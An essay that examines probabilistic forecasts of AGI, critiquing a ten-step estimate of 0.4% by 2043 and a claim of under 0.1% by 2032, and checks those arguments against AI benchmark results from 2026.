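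Small changes to every number have a much larger effect. The average of the ten factors is about 58%. (This is the geometric mean, the single number that gives the same product when multiplied by itself ten times.)

| Average chance per step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 63% | 1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 79% | about 10% |
| 90% | 35% |

The paper's title would be false if the steps averaged about 63% instead of 58%. Halving the chance of failure at every step would turn 60% into 80%, 16% into 58% and 90% into 95%. The product would then rise thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12%.

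Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that an overall probability above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps. That may be true of the cost step, but Sanders himself said that forecasts above 60% for the algorithms were completely reasonable, and he was open to a higher number for the learning step. No one has data that could distinguish a 60% chance of inventing an unknown algorithm from an 80% chance. If all ten estimates are slightly too low, for instance because the same two people made them in the same mood, multiplying them compounds the errors.

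Several steps also depend on the strict definition. Another reader argued that an expensive superhuman AI could be just as dangerous, and that the contest's organisers cared about danger. Removing the steps for cost and robots raises the product to about 4%, and also removing the step for chips and power raises it to about 9%. So much of the gap between 0.4% and the judges' range may come from a disagreement about what the question meant.

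### When one success makes up for another failure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said the result would be too low if they overlooked other routes to the same outcome, or if they used each step's ordinary probability instead of its conditional probability, meaning its probability given that the earlier steps have succeeded. They believed they had avoided both mistakes.

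Multiplying is correct only if every step is necessary. The critic who raised the point about driving illustrated this with five quantities that each follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, so each is equally likely to fall above or below its average. Their sum also has a 50% chance of being above its average. Someone who thinks all five must be above average would calculate 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 3%. The multiplication is right, but the five don't all have to be above average, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another.

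AGI involves trade-offs of this sort. Efficient algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and vice versa. A very capable AI might manage with poor robots. If AGI arrives early, that leaves time before 2043 for slow learning or for recovery from a war.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities throughout. That doesn't answer the critic's objection, because if the five quantities are independent, the conditional probability of each being above average is also 50%, and the product is still 3%. The critic made this point in his next message and added that AGI can still arrive by 2043 even if some things go wrong.

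His complaint was too sweeping in one respect, and he partly withdrew it. The cost step does allow trade-offs, since good software can offset poor chips, and the estimate for chips and power covers a wide range of possible needs. But the forecast leaves out trade-offs between steps. Sanders had a decent defence on robots. Many people around the world would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any companies employ them to do so, which suggests that the robots' bodies are inadequate even when a human controls them.

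The list also includes five events that could slow AGI down and none that could speed it up. Another reader proposed adding three: a race between countries, scientific breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and a boom in investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting an off-course world back on track for 2043, the probability of AGI by then rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still about 3%. The same reader conceded that 5% may be too high, because a world that is off course may be decades behind, while one on course may be only just on time. Sanders accepted that the forecast included no explicit probability for such events, that including one leads to much higher numbers, and that doing so was "very reasonable".

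This exchange is the most damaging to the 0.4% estimate. Multiplying the ten steps gives such a small probability that even an unlikely alternative route to AGI can contribute more.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

The other mistake is using ordinary probabilities where conditional ones belong. For example, in August 2015 Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He divided the campaign into six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following summer.

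One event happening after a forecast of 2% doesn't prove the forecasting method wrong, as with the Olympiad gold medal. But Silver's method had a weakness that was visible at the time. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that Trump's support was solid, giving Trump a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or fragile, giving him 10%. Before the campaign, Trump's chance at each stage would average 50%. But if he survived the first stage, his support would probably be solid, so his chance at the second would be 82%, and it would keep rising with each stage he survived. His chance of surviving all six would be half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Without a common cause linking the stages, the same 50% chances would give 1.6%.

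The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many stages, gives each a modest-looking probability, overlooks alternative routes to the outcome, and ends up with a tiny probability for almost anything, including events that later happen. Several readers dismissed the ten-step argument for this reason alone.

Yudkowsky generalized too quickly from two examples, Silver's forecast and an estimate of whether frozen bodies will ever be revived, and nobody knows the answer to the second. Businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive steps to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works fairly well. This is probably because a business can count how many people complete each step. If 1,000 visitors put an item in the basket and 300 of them pay, then 30% is a true conditional probability, because it comes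 from people who have already got that far. Nobody can count worlds in which researchers have invented the algorithms for AGI, so a forecaster has to imagine one, and it is hard not to imagine it as much like the present.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did try to account for the earlier steps. Their 46% for chips and power is much higher than they would have given otherwise, because a world close to AGI would invest far more in factories. They raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation for similar reasons.

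Some of the other estimates seem to rely on today's conditions instead of those the earlier steps assume. Much of the 30% risk from war comes from Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made today. But that step assumes that chip production has already grown enormously, and much of the growth might be elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the risk they gave for Taiwan might be too high. The learning step has a similar problem. He agreed that slow learning would not be an obstacle if the algorithms existed today, but would be a serious one if they arrived in 2038, with four years to go. The right probability for that step therefore depends on when the algorithms arrive, which the single estimate of 40% doesn't reflect.

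Two of the arguments also rely on the slow progress of driverless cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used it as evidence that the algorithms are missing, and Sanders used it again to argue that learning from the real world is slow. The critic observed that any one of the obstacles would be enough to explain the slow progress. If bad algorithms kept the cars off the road, their absence is weak evidence that learning would be slow with good ones.

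Sanders and the critic disagreed about the arithmetic because they disagreed about how much AI would speed up its own development. The critic thought that automated research would soon bring the other steps within reach, so success at one would make success at the rest very likely. Sanders expected a smaller effect. He reasoned that if AI did half the work at a laboratory with 400 staff, the laboratory would be like one with 800, which would be helpful but not revolutionary, because its researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. He did assume that early forms of AGI would rapidly accelerate progress and investment, and he accepted that people could fairly disagree about how much.

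### Checking the steps before 2043

A forecast for 2043 can't be scored in 2026, but some of the reasoning behind it can be tested early. The price of an hour of AI work is a weak test of the cost step, because that step concerns a system that can do nearly every job, and we can infer little about what the other jobs would cost from a cheap system that does only some of them.

If the computation that chips provide per dollar grew 27% a year, it should have slightly more than doubled between the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2026. The 2023 price was five factors of ten above $25, and even a tenfold rise in computation per dollar would remove only one of them.

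Software could improve faster. In the image-recognition work that Davidson used, better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44 in seven years. Twenty years at that rate would give a factor of about 50,000, which is half the improvement AGI needs on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, even without better chips. The comparison is loose because those savings came on a task that computers could already do. Still, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had treated the amount of computation AGI needs as uncertain but fixed, and Sanders later said that they should have spent some pages on how quickly it would fall.

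He said how progress in driverless cars by 2030 would affect his forecast. Driverless taxis across the United States but few elsewhere would fit his view. He would consider AGI much more likely if the cars could quickly learn the roads and signs of any country by then, and less likely if they still struggled with crowded car parks. So far, the driverless taxis now running in some cities are close to what he expected.

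The steps about regulation, war, pandemics and depressions can't be settled until 2043, since a derailment could come in any year. Unlike the others, regulation is something people choose. Removing the two steps in which humans or AIs decide to slow down raises the product only slightly, to about 0.6%. Even so, if the forecast is low partly because governments will step in, governments can't use it as a reason not to.

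When a step succeeds, its factor becomes 100%. If the algorithms existed, the product would be 0.7%. If the systems could also learn fast, it would be 1.7%, and if they also cost less than $25 an hour, it would be about 10%. These figures assume that the other estimates stay the same, and they would have to be lower if success came late.

### If the list itself is wrong

All ten probabilities depend on the list being a sound way to divide up the problem, so none of them covers the chance that it isn't. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this kind of gap in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth. If a safety calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake is a much bigger worry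 than the calculated risk.

To include model error, a forecaster needs two more numbers: her trust in the model, and the probability she would give if she threw the model away. The answer is a weighted average:

trust × model's probability + (1 − trust) × probability without the model

Suppose she is 90% sure that the ten-step model is sound, and would give AGI by 2043 a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. Most of that, 2 percentage points, comes from her doubt about the model rather than from the ten steps.

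| Trust in the ten-step model | If she would otherwise say 5% | If she would otherwise say 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 75% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 10% |

The judges' range makes 20% a natural choice for someone who shares their outlook. Davidson's calendar-year model, with his central starting probability, gives a figure near 5% for the twenty years from 2023, though for a slightly looser definition.

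Sanders saw no sense in putting an interval around a probability, since the event will either happen or not and the probability already expresses the uncertainty. He argued elsewhere that the 0.4% came from modesty, because he and Allyn-Feuer were unsure about every step and multiplying those uncertain steps gave a small number. He is right that a forecaster should end up with one number, but the weighted average is also one number. It differs from 0.4% because it includes doubt about whether all ten steps are necessary, which the ten factors leave out. That doubt raises the estimated probability of AGI, even though being unsure whether each of ten necessary steps will happen does justify confidence that they won't all happen.

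A forecaster who would otherwise say 20% must be about 97% sure of the model to justify "less than 1%". That is a lot of confidence to place in a list whose own author accepted that leaving out favourable events was open to reasonable challenge. If she would otherwise say 5%, about 87% is enough, so someone who already thought AGI by 2043 unlikely can defend "less than 1%" under this strict definition without extraordinary confidence in the ten steps.

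## Less than 0.1% by 2032: a 2025 claim and the weaker claims near it

Yarrow Bouchard posted *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 October 2025, during a week when the site encouraged members to publish rough drafts. Bouchard argued for a lower probability than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had, and over a shorter period, but gave almost no numbers in support, whereas they had given ten. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, challenged one sentence of the post the next day, and the two argued about it at length in the comments. They already agreed that today's language models won't become AGI, so most of their dispute was about what could justify such a low probability.

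### A worse chance than Jill Stein's

Bouchard set a high standard for AGI. It must think, plan, learn and solve problems as people do. If a person can learn something from one example, AGI must be able to as well. If people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, AGI must be at least that reliable. It must also adapt to new problems and produce original ideas at least as well as people can. Bouchard thought only a system like this could plausibly automate all human labour. A reader replied that AI could do so even if it learned less efficiently than people.

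Bouchard used "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years to mean a lower chance than Jill Stein winning the American presidency for the Green Party in 2028, or "significantly less than a 0.1% chance". Bouchard was more than 95% confident in this. Three weeks later, in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard repeated the claim with a fixed date, the end of 2032.

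The figure of less than 0.1% by 2032 is closer to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% over twenty years than it looks. If the chance is the same every year, their estimate comes to about 0.14% over seven years.

People have excellent reasons to believe that Stein's chance of winning is tiny. Green candidates lost all eight presidential elections from 1996 to 2024, so the rule of succession would give the next one a 1/10 chance. Nobody believes that figure, because no Green candidate has won even 3% of the vote, and polls would show millions of voters switching long before election day. Forecasters know how candidates win and can see that it isn't happening. For AGI, there is no agreed list of what must happen first and no equivalent of a poll. Bouchard later accepted that such a comparison works only if readers already share the writer's sense of how unlikely the other event is.

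### From an obscure paper to AGI in seven years

Most of Bouchard's post argued from benchmarks, workplace studies and the limits of scaling that large language models won't become AGI. If so, AGI by 2032 would need a different approach, or "paradigm". Bouchard expected researchers to find a better one eventually but thought nobody could tell when. Bouchard wrote that even if they found it soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes challenged this last claim.

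The post supported it with a point about computing power. A common estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly as many as each of the world's three fastest supercomputers. Bouchard observed that AI companies can afford that much computing power for a product, but most researchers can't afford it to test an unproven idea. It would take about 1,000 chips and cost $2,500 an hour at the 2023 prices Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. A university group couldn't experiment for long at that price, though a company could take over an idea that had worked on a small scale. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less computation than today's language models, but he asked Bouchard only to accept that estimates vary too widely to support a confident conclusion.

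Byrnes's main argument was an imaginary prediction from 2018. Someone describes an approach to AI that has only a paper or two behind it and that almost nobody takes seriously. The best AI of the day can't pass a science test for 13-year-olds. She predicts that within seven years, people will have put hundreds of billions of dollars into this approach and written 40,000 papers about it, and its programs will pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called this extremely unlikely in 2018, but it is roughly what happened with language models.

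This shows that in AI, a strong feeling that something can't happen in seven years is unreliable. It doesn't show that anyone can get from an idea to AGI in seven years, since Byrnes doesn't count language models as AGI and thinks they never will become AGI.

Bouchard replied that if language models do lead to AGI, they have already taken seven years without getting there, and people who expect AGI soon mostly allow another two to seven, which makes nine to fourteen in total. If language models don't lead to AGI, their fast progress shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, which Bouchard had never doubted. This is a good answer to anyone who treats language models as a precedent for reaching AGI in seven years, but it gives no reason to think that the next approach will take longer.

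Byrnes also thought a new approach could develop faster now than in 2018, because researchers have far more computing power, better software and more experience with large experiments. Another commenter, titotal, objected that people had built much of this for the current kind of AI, and that a different kind would face different bottlenecks. Byrnes agreed that only some of it would carry over. Bouchard added that people with unusual ideas struggle to get funding, so whoever has published the key insight may now be working on something else.

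### Under 10%, or just not above 90%

Byrnes complained that Bouchard was defending a weaker claim than the one in the post. He set out both:

- **Strong claim:** the chance that a new approach takes as little as seven years to go from obscure papers to AGI is extremely low, say under 10%.
- **Weak claim:** that chance is not overwhelmingly high, say under 90%, and it could plausibly take longer.

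He rejected the strong claim and accepted the weak one, saying that even he might not go above 90%. His median guess for AGI was somewhat later than 2032, so he didn't think AGI by then was likely either.

Someone who gives the seven-year path a 50% chance accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. Bouchard's observation that a lot of progress isn't always enough progress is a good reason not to be 90% sure of AGI in seven years, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 50% and 5%. To move from 50% to 10%, a forecaster needs evidence that is nine times as probable if the approach takes longer than seven years as it is if the approach doesn't. To move from 50% to 0.1%, she needs evidence that is 999 times as probable. Seven years of rapid progress that stopped short of AGI is much weaker evidence than that.

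Bouchard also cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that predicting the content of future science would require discovering it first. Bouchard concluded that nobody can know what new science is likely, and that guessing at probabilities for it is nearly pointless. Byrnes replied that if nobody can know how long a new approach will take, that is no reason to think success within seven years extremely unlikely. Taken literally, "nobody can know" supports neither the strong claim nor the weak one, since someone who thinks no probability can be assigned can't say it is below 10% or below 90%. In practice, people tend to turn ignorance into a middling probability, which fits only the weak claim.

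Byrnes did this himself when he suggested starting at about 50% for seven years or less. Someone just as ignorant could start at 50% for three years or for thirty, so the choice isn't neutral. It is more careful to set a shortest and a longest possible time and treat each doubling in between as equally likely, though the answer then depends on the range.

| Range of possible times | Chance of seven years or less |
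|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years | 42% |
| 3 to 300 years | 18% |
| 5 to 500 years | 7% |

A forecaster can reach the strong claim by assuming that the work must take at least five years, but she then has to defend that minimum. To reach 0.1% with a range of the same width, she would need a minimum less than two weeks short of seven years.

When Byrnes pressed for a reason, Bouchard agreed the complaint was reasonable and said the sentence rested on an intuition from watching progress in AI and, to some extent, other fields. In a later reply, Bouchard pointed out that the sentence had never included a number. The post had also called AGI by 2032 "extremely unlikely" and did give a number for that claim, so Bouchard thought it understandable that Byrnes had read 0.1% into both. Byrnes said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if the figure had been under 20%.

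An intuition from someone who follows the field closely is some evidence. But Bouchard disliked inventing probabilities and compared a useful one to telling a friend that a first date was "a 7 out of 10". A rating like that can distinguish unlikely from very unlikely, but not 1% from 0.1%.

### Seven years, forty-one or seventy-three

They compared past cases instead of making a calculation. Byrnes had offered language models as a case, and Bouchard suggested four alternatives. One runs from backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, to AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom. Another runs from the start of connectionism, the attempt to build intelligence from networks of simple units, to AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go. The last two are estimates by Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, winners of the Turing Award, computing's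 highest prize. Each published a plan in 2022 for reaching AGI by a route other than language models.

| Case | Period | Years | What stands at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2018–2025 | 7 | programs that pass most written tests |
| Backpropagation to AlexNet | 1970–2011 | 41 | a program that recognises images |
| Connectionism to AlphaGo | 1943–2016 | 73 | a program that plays go |
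| LeCun's plan | 2022–2034 or later | at least 12 | human-level AI, by his estimate |
| Sutton's plan | 2022–2030 | 8 | a 25% chance of understanding intelligence, by his estimate |

The start dates are very flexible. Backpropagation appeared in 1970 as a general mathematical technique, but it became popular for training neural networks only in 1986. Counting from 1986 to AlexNet's contest victory in 2012 gives 26 years instead of 41. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, seven years after its first GPT model, 55 years after backpropagation and 82 years after the start of connectionism. Any of these periods could count as the time language models took to develop.

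The atomic bomb has the same problem, even though that project succeeded. The first bomb exploded almost twelve years after Szilard thought of a chain reaction, but less than seven years after scientists discovered that uranium splits.

The completed intervals in the table all end in something short of AGI. If the long ones were measured to AGI instead, they would still be running, which favours Bouchard. But much of the wait for AlexNet was for faster computers and larger image collections. A new approach would start with the computers of the 2020s, although it might need something else that nobody has yet.

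Both were also free to choose their examples. Byrnes picked the most spectacular success in the history of AI, and Bouchard picked two long waits from the same history. Bouchard admitted that the answer depends on the examples chosen, and that perhaps none is particularly apt.

The two researchers' estimates are more relevant, because they concern the kind of project in dispute. In 2024 LeCun said his plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though it is unclear whether he meant that anyone could then build AGI. Bouchard treated both estimates as goals, since successful researchers tend to believe strongly in their own ideas. LeCun has told people to distrust anyone who promises AGI in ten years, himself included. Byrnes answered that inventors can also be too pessimistic about their own work, as Wilbur Wright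 was.

LeCun's estimate supports Bouchard, because if even an enthusiast expects his plan to take until at least 2034, it is unlikely to produce AGI by 2032. But Sutton's 25% is difficult to reduce to 0.1%. Suppose a forecaster gives Sutton's estimate only a one in ten chance of being realistic and otherwise ignores it. Suppose she also gives researchers only a one in ten chance of being able to build AGI by the end of 2032 once they understand intelligence. The result is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.25%, which is still above 0.1%.

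Counting past cases doesn't produce a low probability either. Suppose all five cases count as failures to get from a new approach to AGI in seven years. The rule of succession then gives the next approach a 1/7 chance, about 14%, which is higher than even the 10% in Byrnes's strong claim. It would take nine failures to get below 10% and about a thousand to reach 0.1%.

Five is also a generous count of failures. The seven-year periods for LeCun's and Sutton's plans don't end until 2029, so neither has failed yet. The other three cases all come from the history of neural networks and overlap heavily. The rule gives 1/5 if they count as three failures and 1/3 if they count as one, but with so few cases these numbers mostly reflect the rule's generous starting point.

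The disputed sentence is conditional on researchers having found an approach that leads to AGI, so the forecaster needs to know how long successful approaches take. For AGI, there are no examples. A sceptic might want to add the many approaches to AI that researchers have tried since the 1950s, none of which produced AGI within seven years, but the ones that don't lead to AGI are not in this reference class.

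### What a total of 0.1% requires

If Bouchard is right that language models have no chance of becoming AGI, the probability of AGI by 2032 is the chance that the right approach exists early enough, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, someone turns it into AGI in time. For the product to stay under 0.1%, the higher one chance is, the lower the other must be.

| Chance of AGI in time, if the right approach exists | Chance that the right approach exists must be below |
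|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |

A forecaster who accepts Byrnes's strong claim at its upper limit of 10% must therefore be more than 99% sure that the right approach won't exist early enough. But Byrnes pointed out that researchers have been working on many little-known approaches for years or decades, and that one of them may already be the right one. Bouchard answered, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" and said the chance that someone has already thought of the right approach is basically unknowable.

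That is a sensible answer, but it is inconsistent with being 99% sure that no such approach exists. If "who knows" means about 50%, the chance of turning such an approach into AGI by 2032, given that one exists, must be below 0.2%. Almost all the support for the headline number must then come from the sentence based on intuition.

An approach conceived before the 2025 post also has more than seven years to produce AGI by 2032. One published in 2015 could take 17 years and still produce it in 2032. Bouchard would then be wrong about AGI by 2032 even though he was right that seven years from conception isn't enough. The seven-year limit matches the forecast only for an approach conceived around the time of the post. One conceived in 2029 would have about three years.

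The total so far doesn't include the chance that language models become AGI. Someone who is 99% sure that they won't by 2032 still gives them a 1% chance, which is ten times the 0.1% limit for all approaches combined. Language models and new approaches can also overlap, because researchers might combine a language model with a new way of learning. The chance of that has to fit within the same 0.1%.

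Suppose a forecaster is pessimistic at every step. She gives a 10% chance that the right approach exists early enough, a 10% chance that someone could then turn it into AGI in time, and a 0.5% chance that language models get there. Her total is 1.5%. She thinks AGI by 2032 is very unlikely, but her estimate is still 15 times Bouchard's upper limit.

### Ninety-five percent sure of less than 0.1%

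Bouchard's confidence of more than 95% is a separate problem, because it presumably leaves up to a 5% chance that the right figure, given all the evidence, was above 0.1%. If the right figure in that case is 10%, a 5% chance of it adds 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%, to the probability of AGI. That is five times the stated limit, even if the probability of AGI is zero whenever Bouchard is right.

This is the weighted average from the ten-step forecast, but it uses trust in a single claim instead of trust in a model. The table shows how much the doubt adds at different levels of confidence.

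| Confidence in "under 0.1%" | If the right figure is otherwise 3% | If it is otherwise 10% | If it is otherwise 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A forecaster who is 95% confident in her argument can stay below 0.1% only if she expects the right figure to average less than 2% if the argument is wrong. Davidson's model gives roughly 3% for these seven years, which is too high. Bouchard wrote "upwards of 95%", which could mean 99.5%, and that would remove most of the problem. But it would require an argument with only a one in 200 chance of being wrong, and Bouchard's argument rests partly on an intuition.

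Perhaps the 95% meant that new evidence was unlikely to change the forecast. The same arithmetic applies, because a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that next year's evidence will raise her probability to 10%, it should already be at least 0.5%.

Bouchard introduced the figure with "if I had to give a number", in a post labelled as rough, and both numbers may be honest expressions of strong disbelief. But someone using the forecast to make a decision needs a single probability, and the two numbers together imply one well above 0.1% unless the fallback is very low.

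### Three disagreements about scope

Bouchard and Byrnes disagreed partly about what Bouchard was forecasting. The post's title covers every route to AGI, but nearly all its evidence concerns language models. Byrnes skipped most of that evidence because he already agreed with its conclusion about language models. Bouchard explained that he focused on them because many effective altruists began to take near-term AGI seriously after ChatGPT, and that other routes were too abstract to argue about in a post of about 2,000 words. That is a fair reason to write about language models, but it doesn't justify giving the other routes almost no probability. Byrnes would have had little to dispute if the title had been about language models alone.

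Bouchard and Byrnes also measured from different starting points. Bouchard counted from the conception of an approach. Byrnes eventually said they both agreed that it takes much more than seven years to get from the first obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He disputed only the time from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, but Byrnes still comes close to accepting Bouchard's sentence as written. Their agreement supports the headline forecast much less, because some of those years have already passed for existing approaches.

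Byrnes guessed that once a new approach had clearly outperformed current language models, AGI and superintelligence would follow within two years. This guess depends on his own theory of how AGI will arrive, and is no better supported than Bouchard's intuition.

Finally, Byrnes thought readers would take the post to imply that preparing for AGI isn't urgent. Bouchard insisted that the post was only a forecast and took no position on preparation. The wording supports Bouchard's account, but the context makes Byrnes's reading understandable. Bouchard had chosen seven years because many effective altruists expected AGI in two to seven years, and had told Byrnes it was unwise to plan one's whole life around such speculation.

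### When is a small chance worth acting on?

Byrnes argued that people should prepare for some unlikely dangers. He suggested acting on a chance of 10%, or even 1%, and in some circumstances less. It makes sense to move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. Governments try to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists without being sure that any terrorist is trying to get one.

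The right threshold depends on three things: what the precaution costs, how large the loss would be, and how much of that loss the precaution would prevent. A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

probability of the event > cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

Moving a heater takes little effort and could save a house, so it is worth doing even if a fire is very unlikely. For AGI, suppose, using invented figures, that a research programme costs $1 billion, AGI by 2032 would cause losses of $100 trillion on average, and the programme would prevent a thousandth of those losses. The programme would save $100 billion if AGI arrives by 2032, so it is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 1%. At 0.1%, it is worth paying for only if the research is ten times as effective. The difference between 1% and 0.1% can therefore change a decision, but so can a tenfold error in estimating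 how well the research works.

Bouchard doubted that anyone could know which precautions would work, and described two possible futures to show why. In one, AGI arrives suddenly, is very hard to control, and combines deep learning with older methods of symbolic reasoning. In the other, scientists copy a mouse's brain in a computer around 2065 and a human brain around 2125, and the copies improve gradually for another forty years. The two dates come from a survey of neuroscientists. Bouchard thought it would be very difficult to find a precaution that made sense in both futures, and wanted a reason to believe that any precaution wouldn't make things worse. A precaution that prevents none of the loss isn't justified, however high the probability.

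Byrnes's own work is a partial answer. He has studied LeCun's published plan and argued that it leaves a technical safety problem unsolved, and he believes he may be the only person working on that problem. Researchers can therefore examine some designs before anyone builds them, but the usefulness of that work still depends on whether AGI resembles one of those designs.

Many other predictions would also meet a low threshold, because somebody will give almost any frightening prediction a 1% chance, and nobody can prepare for all of them. AGI differs from most of these predictions in that large, well-funded companies are trying to build it. But a sceptic can accept the 1% and still prefer to spend the money on a disease that kills people every year, particularly if AI safety already has enough funding that more would add little.

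Even if AGI is unlikely by 2032, the right time to start preparing also depends on how long preparation takes. If it takes thirty years, planners need to know the chance of AGI by the 2050s, and the post gave no figure for that. Bouchard accepted that someone could argue for starting now even if AGI is 50 or 100 years away. Byrnes thinks people should have been doing more of this work as early as 1995. He rejects waiting until the time left before AGI equals the time needed to prepare, because nobody will know either figure until it is too late. But having a good reason to prepare for a 1% chance of AGI doesn't show that the chance is that high.

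## How the reasons for the 0.1% claim stood a year later

The evidence that Byrnes didn't challenge is the easiest part of Bouchard's case to check, because it describes what AI systems could and couldn't do in autumn 2025. Bouchard told Byrnes that significant improvement in the areas where AI was weak would be a reason to believe AGI was closer. By October 2026, AI had improved enormously in some of those areas and much less in others.

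| Reason given in October or November 2025 | Part of Bouchard's definition of AGI it concerns |
|---|---|
| The best AI scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles | adapting to new problems |
| AI failed at long tasks on a computer | reliability, adapting to new problems |
| Language models had produced no new ideas | original ideas |
| Companies gained little from AI | none directly |
| Scaling was running into limits | none, since it concerns one route to AGI |
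| AI learned thousands of times more slowly than people | learning from few examples |

### Puzzles and unfamiliar games

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Bouchard said people solved about 100% of the puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* that an AI had scored 92.5%.

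The puzzles matter for Bouchard's definition because they test whether a system can handle a problem it hasn't practised. But developers knew the format and could train their systems on similar puzzles, so the high score in 2026 is weaker evidence that AI can adapt than the low score in 2025 was evidence that it couldn't.

In a footnote, Bouchard had suggested a harder test: having an AI play a newly released video game. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, is close to that. It puts the system into small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view.

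In November 2025 Bouchard doubted that AI had become much better at generalising in the previous ten years. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with that doubt, unless the games test something other than generalisation. However, the games are far simpler than an unfamiliar job, and the standard score is still well below what people achieve.

### Long tasks on a computer

In October 2025 Bouchard thought that AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, mostly didn't work, and did not expect them to improve rapidly. Language models had learned from millions of books and much of the internet, but no similar collection of data existed for agents. Bouchard said that learning by trial and error had succeeded in Go but failed in games with many more possible actions.

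METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months before Bouchard's post, had a horizon of about three and a half hours in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

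Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also describes AI completing very large software projects. Two models from late 2025 had already done better than its writer expected, and the next models beat the writer's raised expectations too. So for software, Bouchard's prediction about agents was wrong within months.

It is less clear what this means for other work. The projects Redwood Research describes are easy to check, but Bouchard had argued that software can't grade most of what people do. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* uses METR's measure as an example of how AI forecasts have spread unwarranted confidence without making people much better informed.

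METR's measure also requires success only half the time, whereas Bouchard's AGI must be right 99.999% of the time on any task where people are that reliable. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work, one with a 16-hour horizon would fail about 4% of one-hour tasks. To fail only one in 100,000 of those tasks, it would need a horizon of about 69,000 hours, or some 35 years of full-time work.

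That is about twelve doublings from 16 hours. Redwood Research put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months. At that pace, twelve doublings from the spring of 2026 would end in late 2029, and at half that pace, in 2033. Real mistakes probably don't follow such a simple pattern, and the trend could stop at any time. Still, a forecaster who uses unreliability to justify 0.1% has to be almost certain that the trend will stop or that it won't extend beyond software.

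### New ideas

Bouchard's strongest claim was that language models had not produced a single correct new idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, despite being trained on nearly everything people have written. Bouchard thought that even a million times more data and computation might not be enough to produce one.

A reader of the October post disagreed and offered to bet that within two years AI would be solving open mathematical problems by combining results from the literature. Bouchard replied that mathematicians were using language models only as search tools. But Bouchard would count it as a new idea if a model read the literature and came up with new proofs on request.

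On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If even a few of the results are correct and new, Bouchard's claim no longer holds for mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the result is new or interesting, and OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to read the manuscripts.

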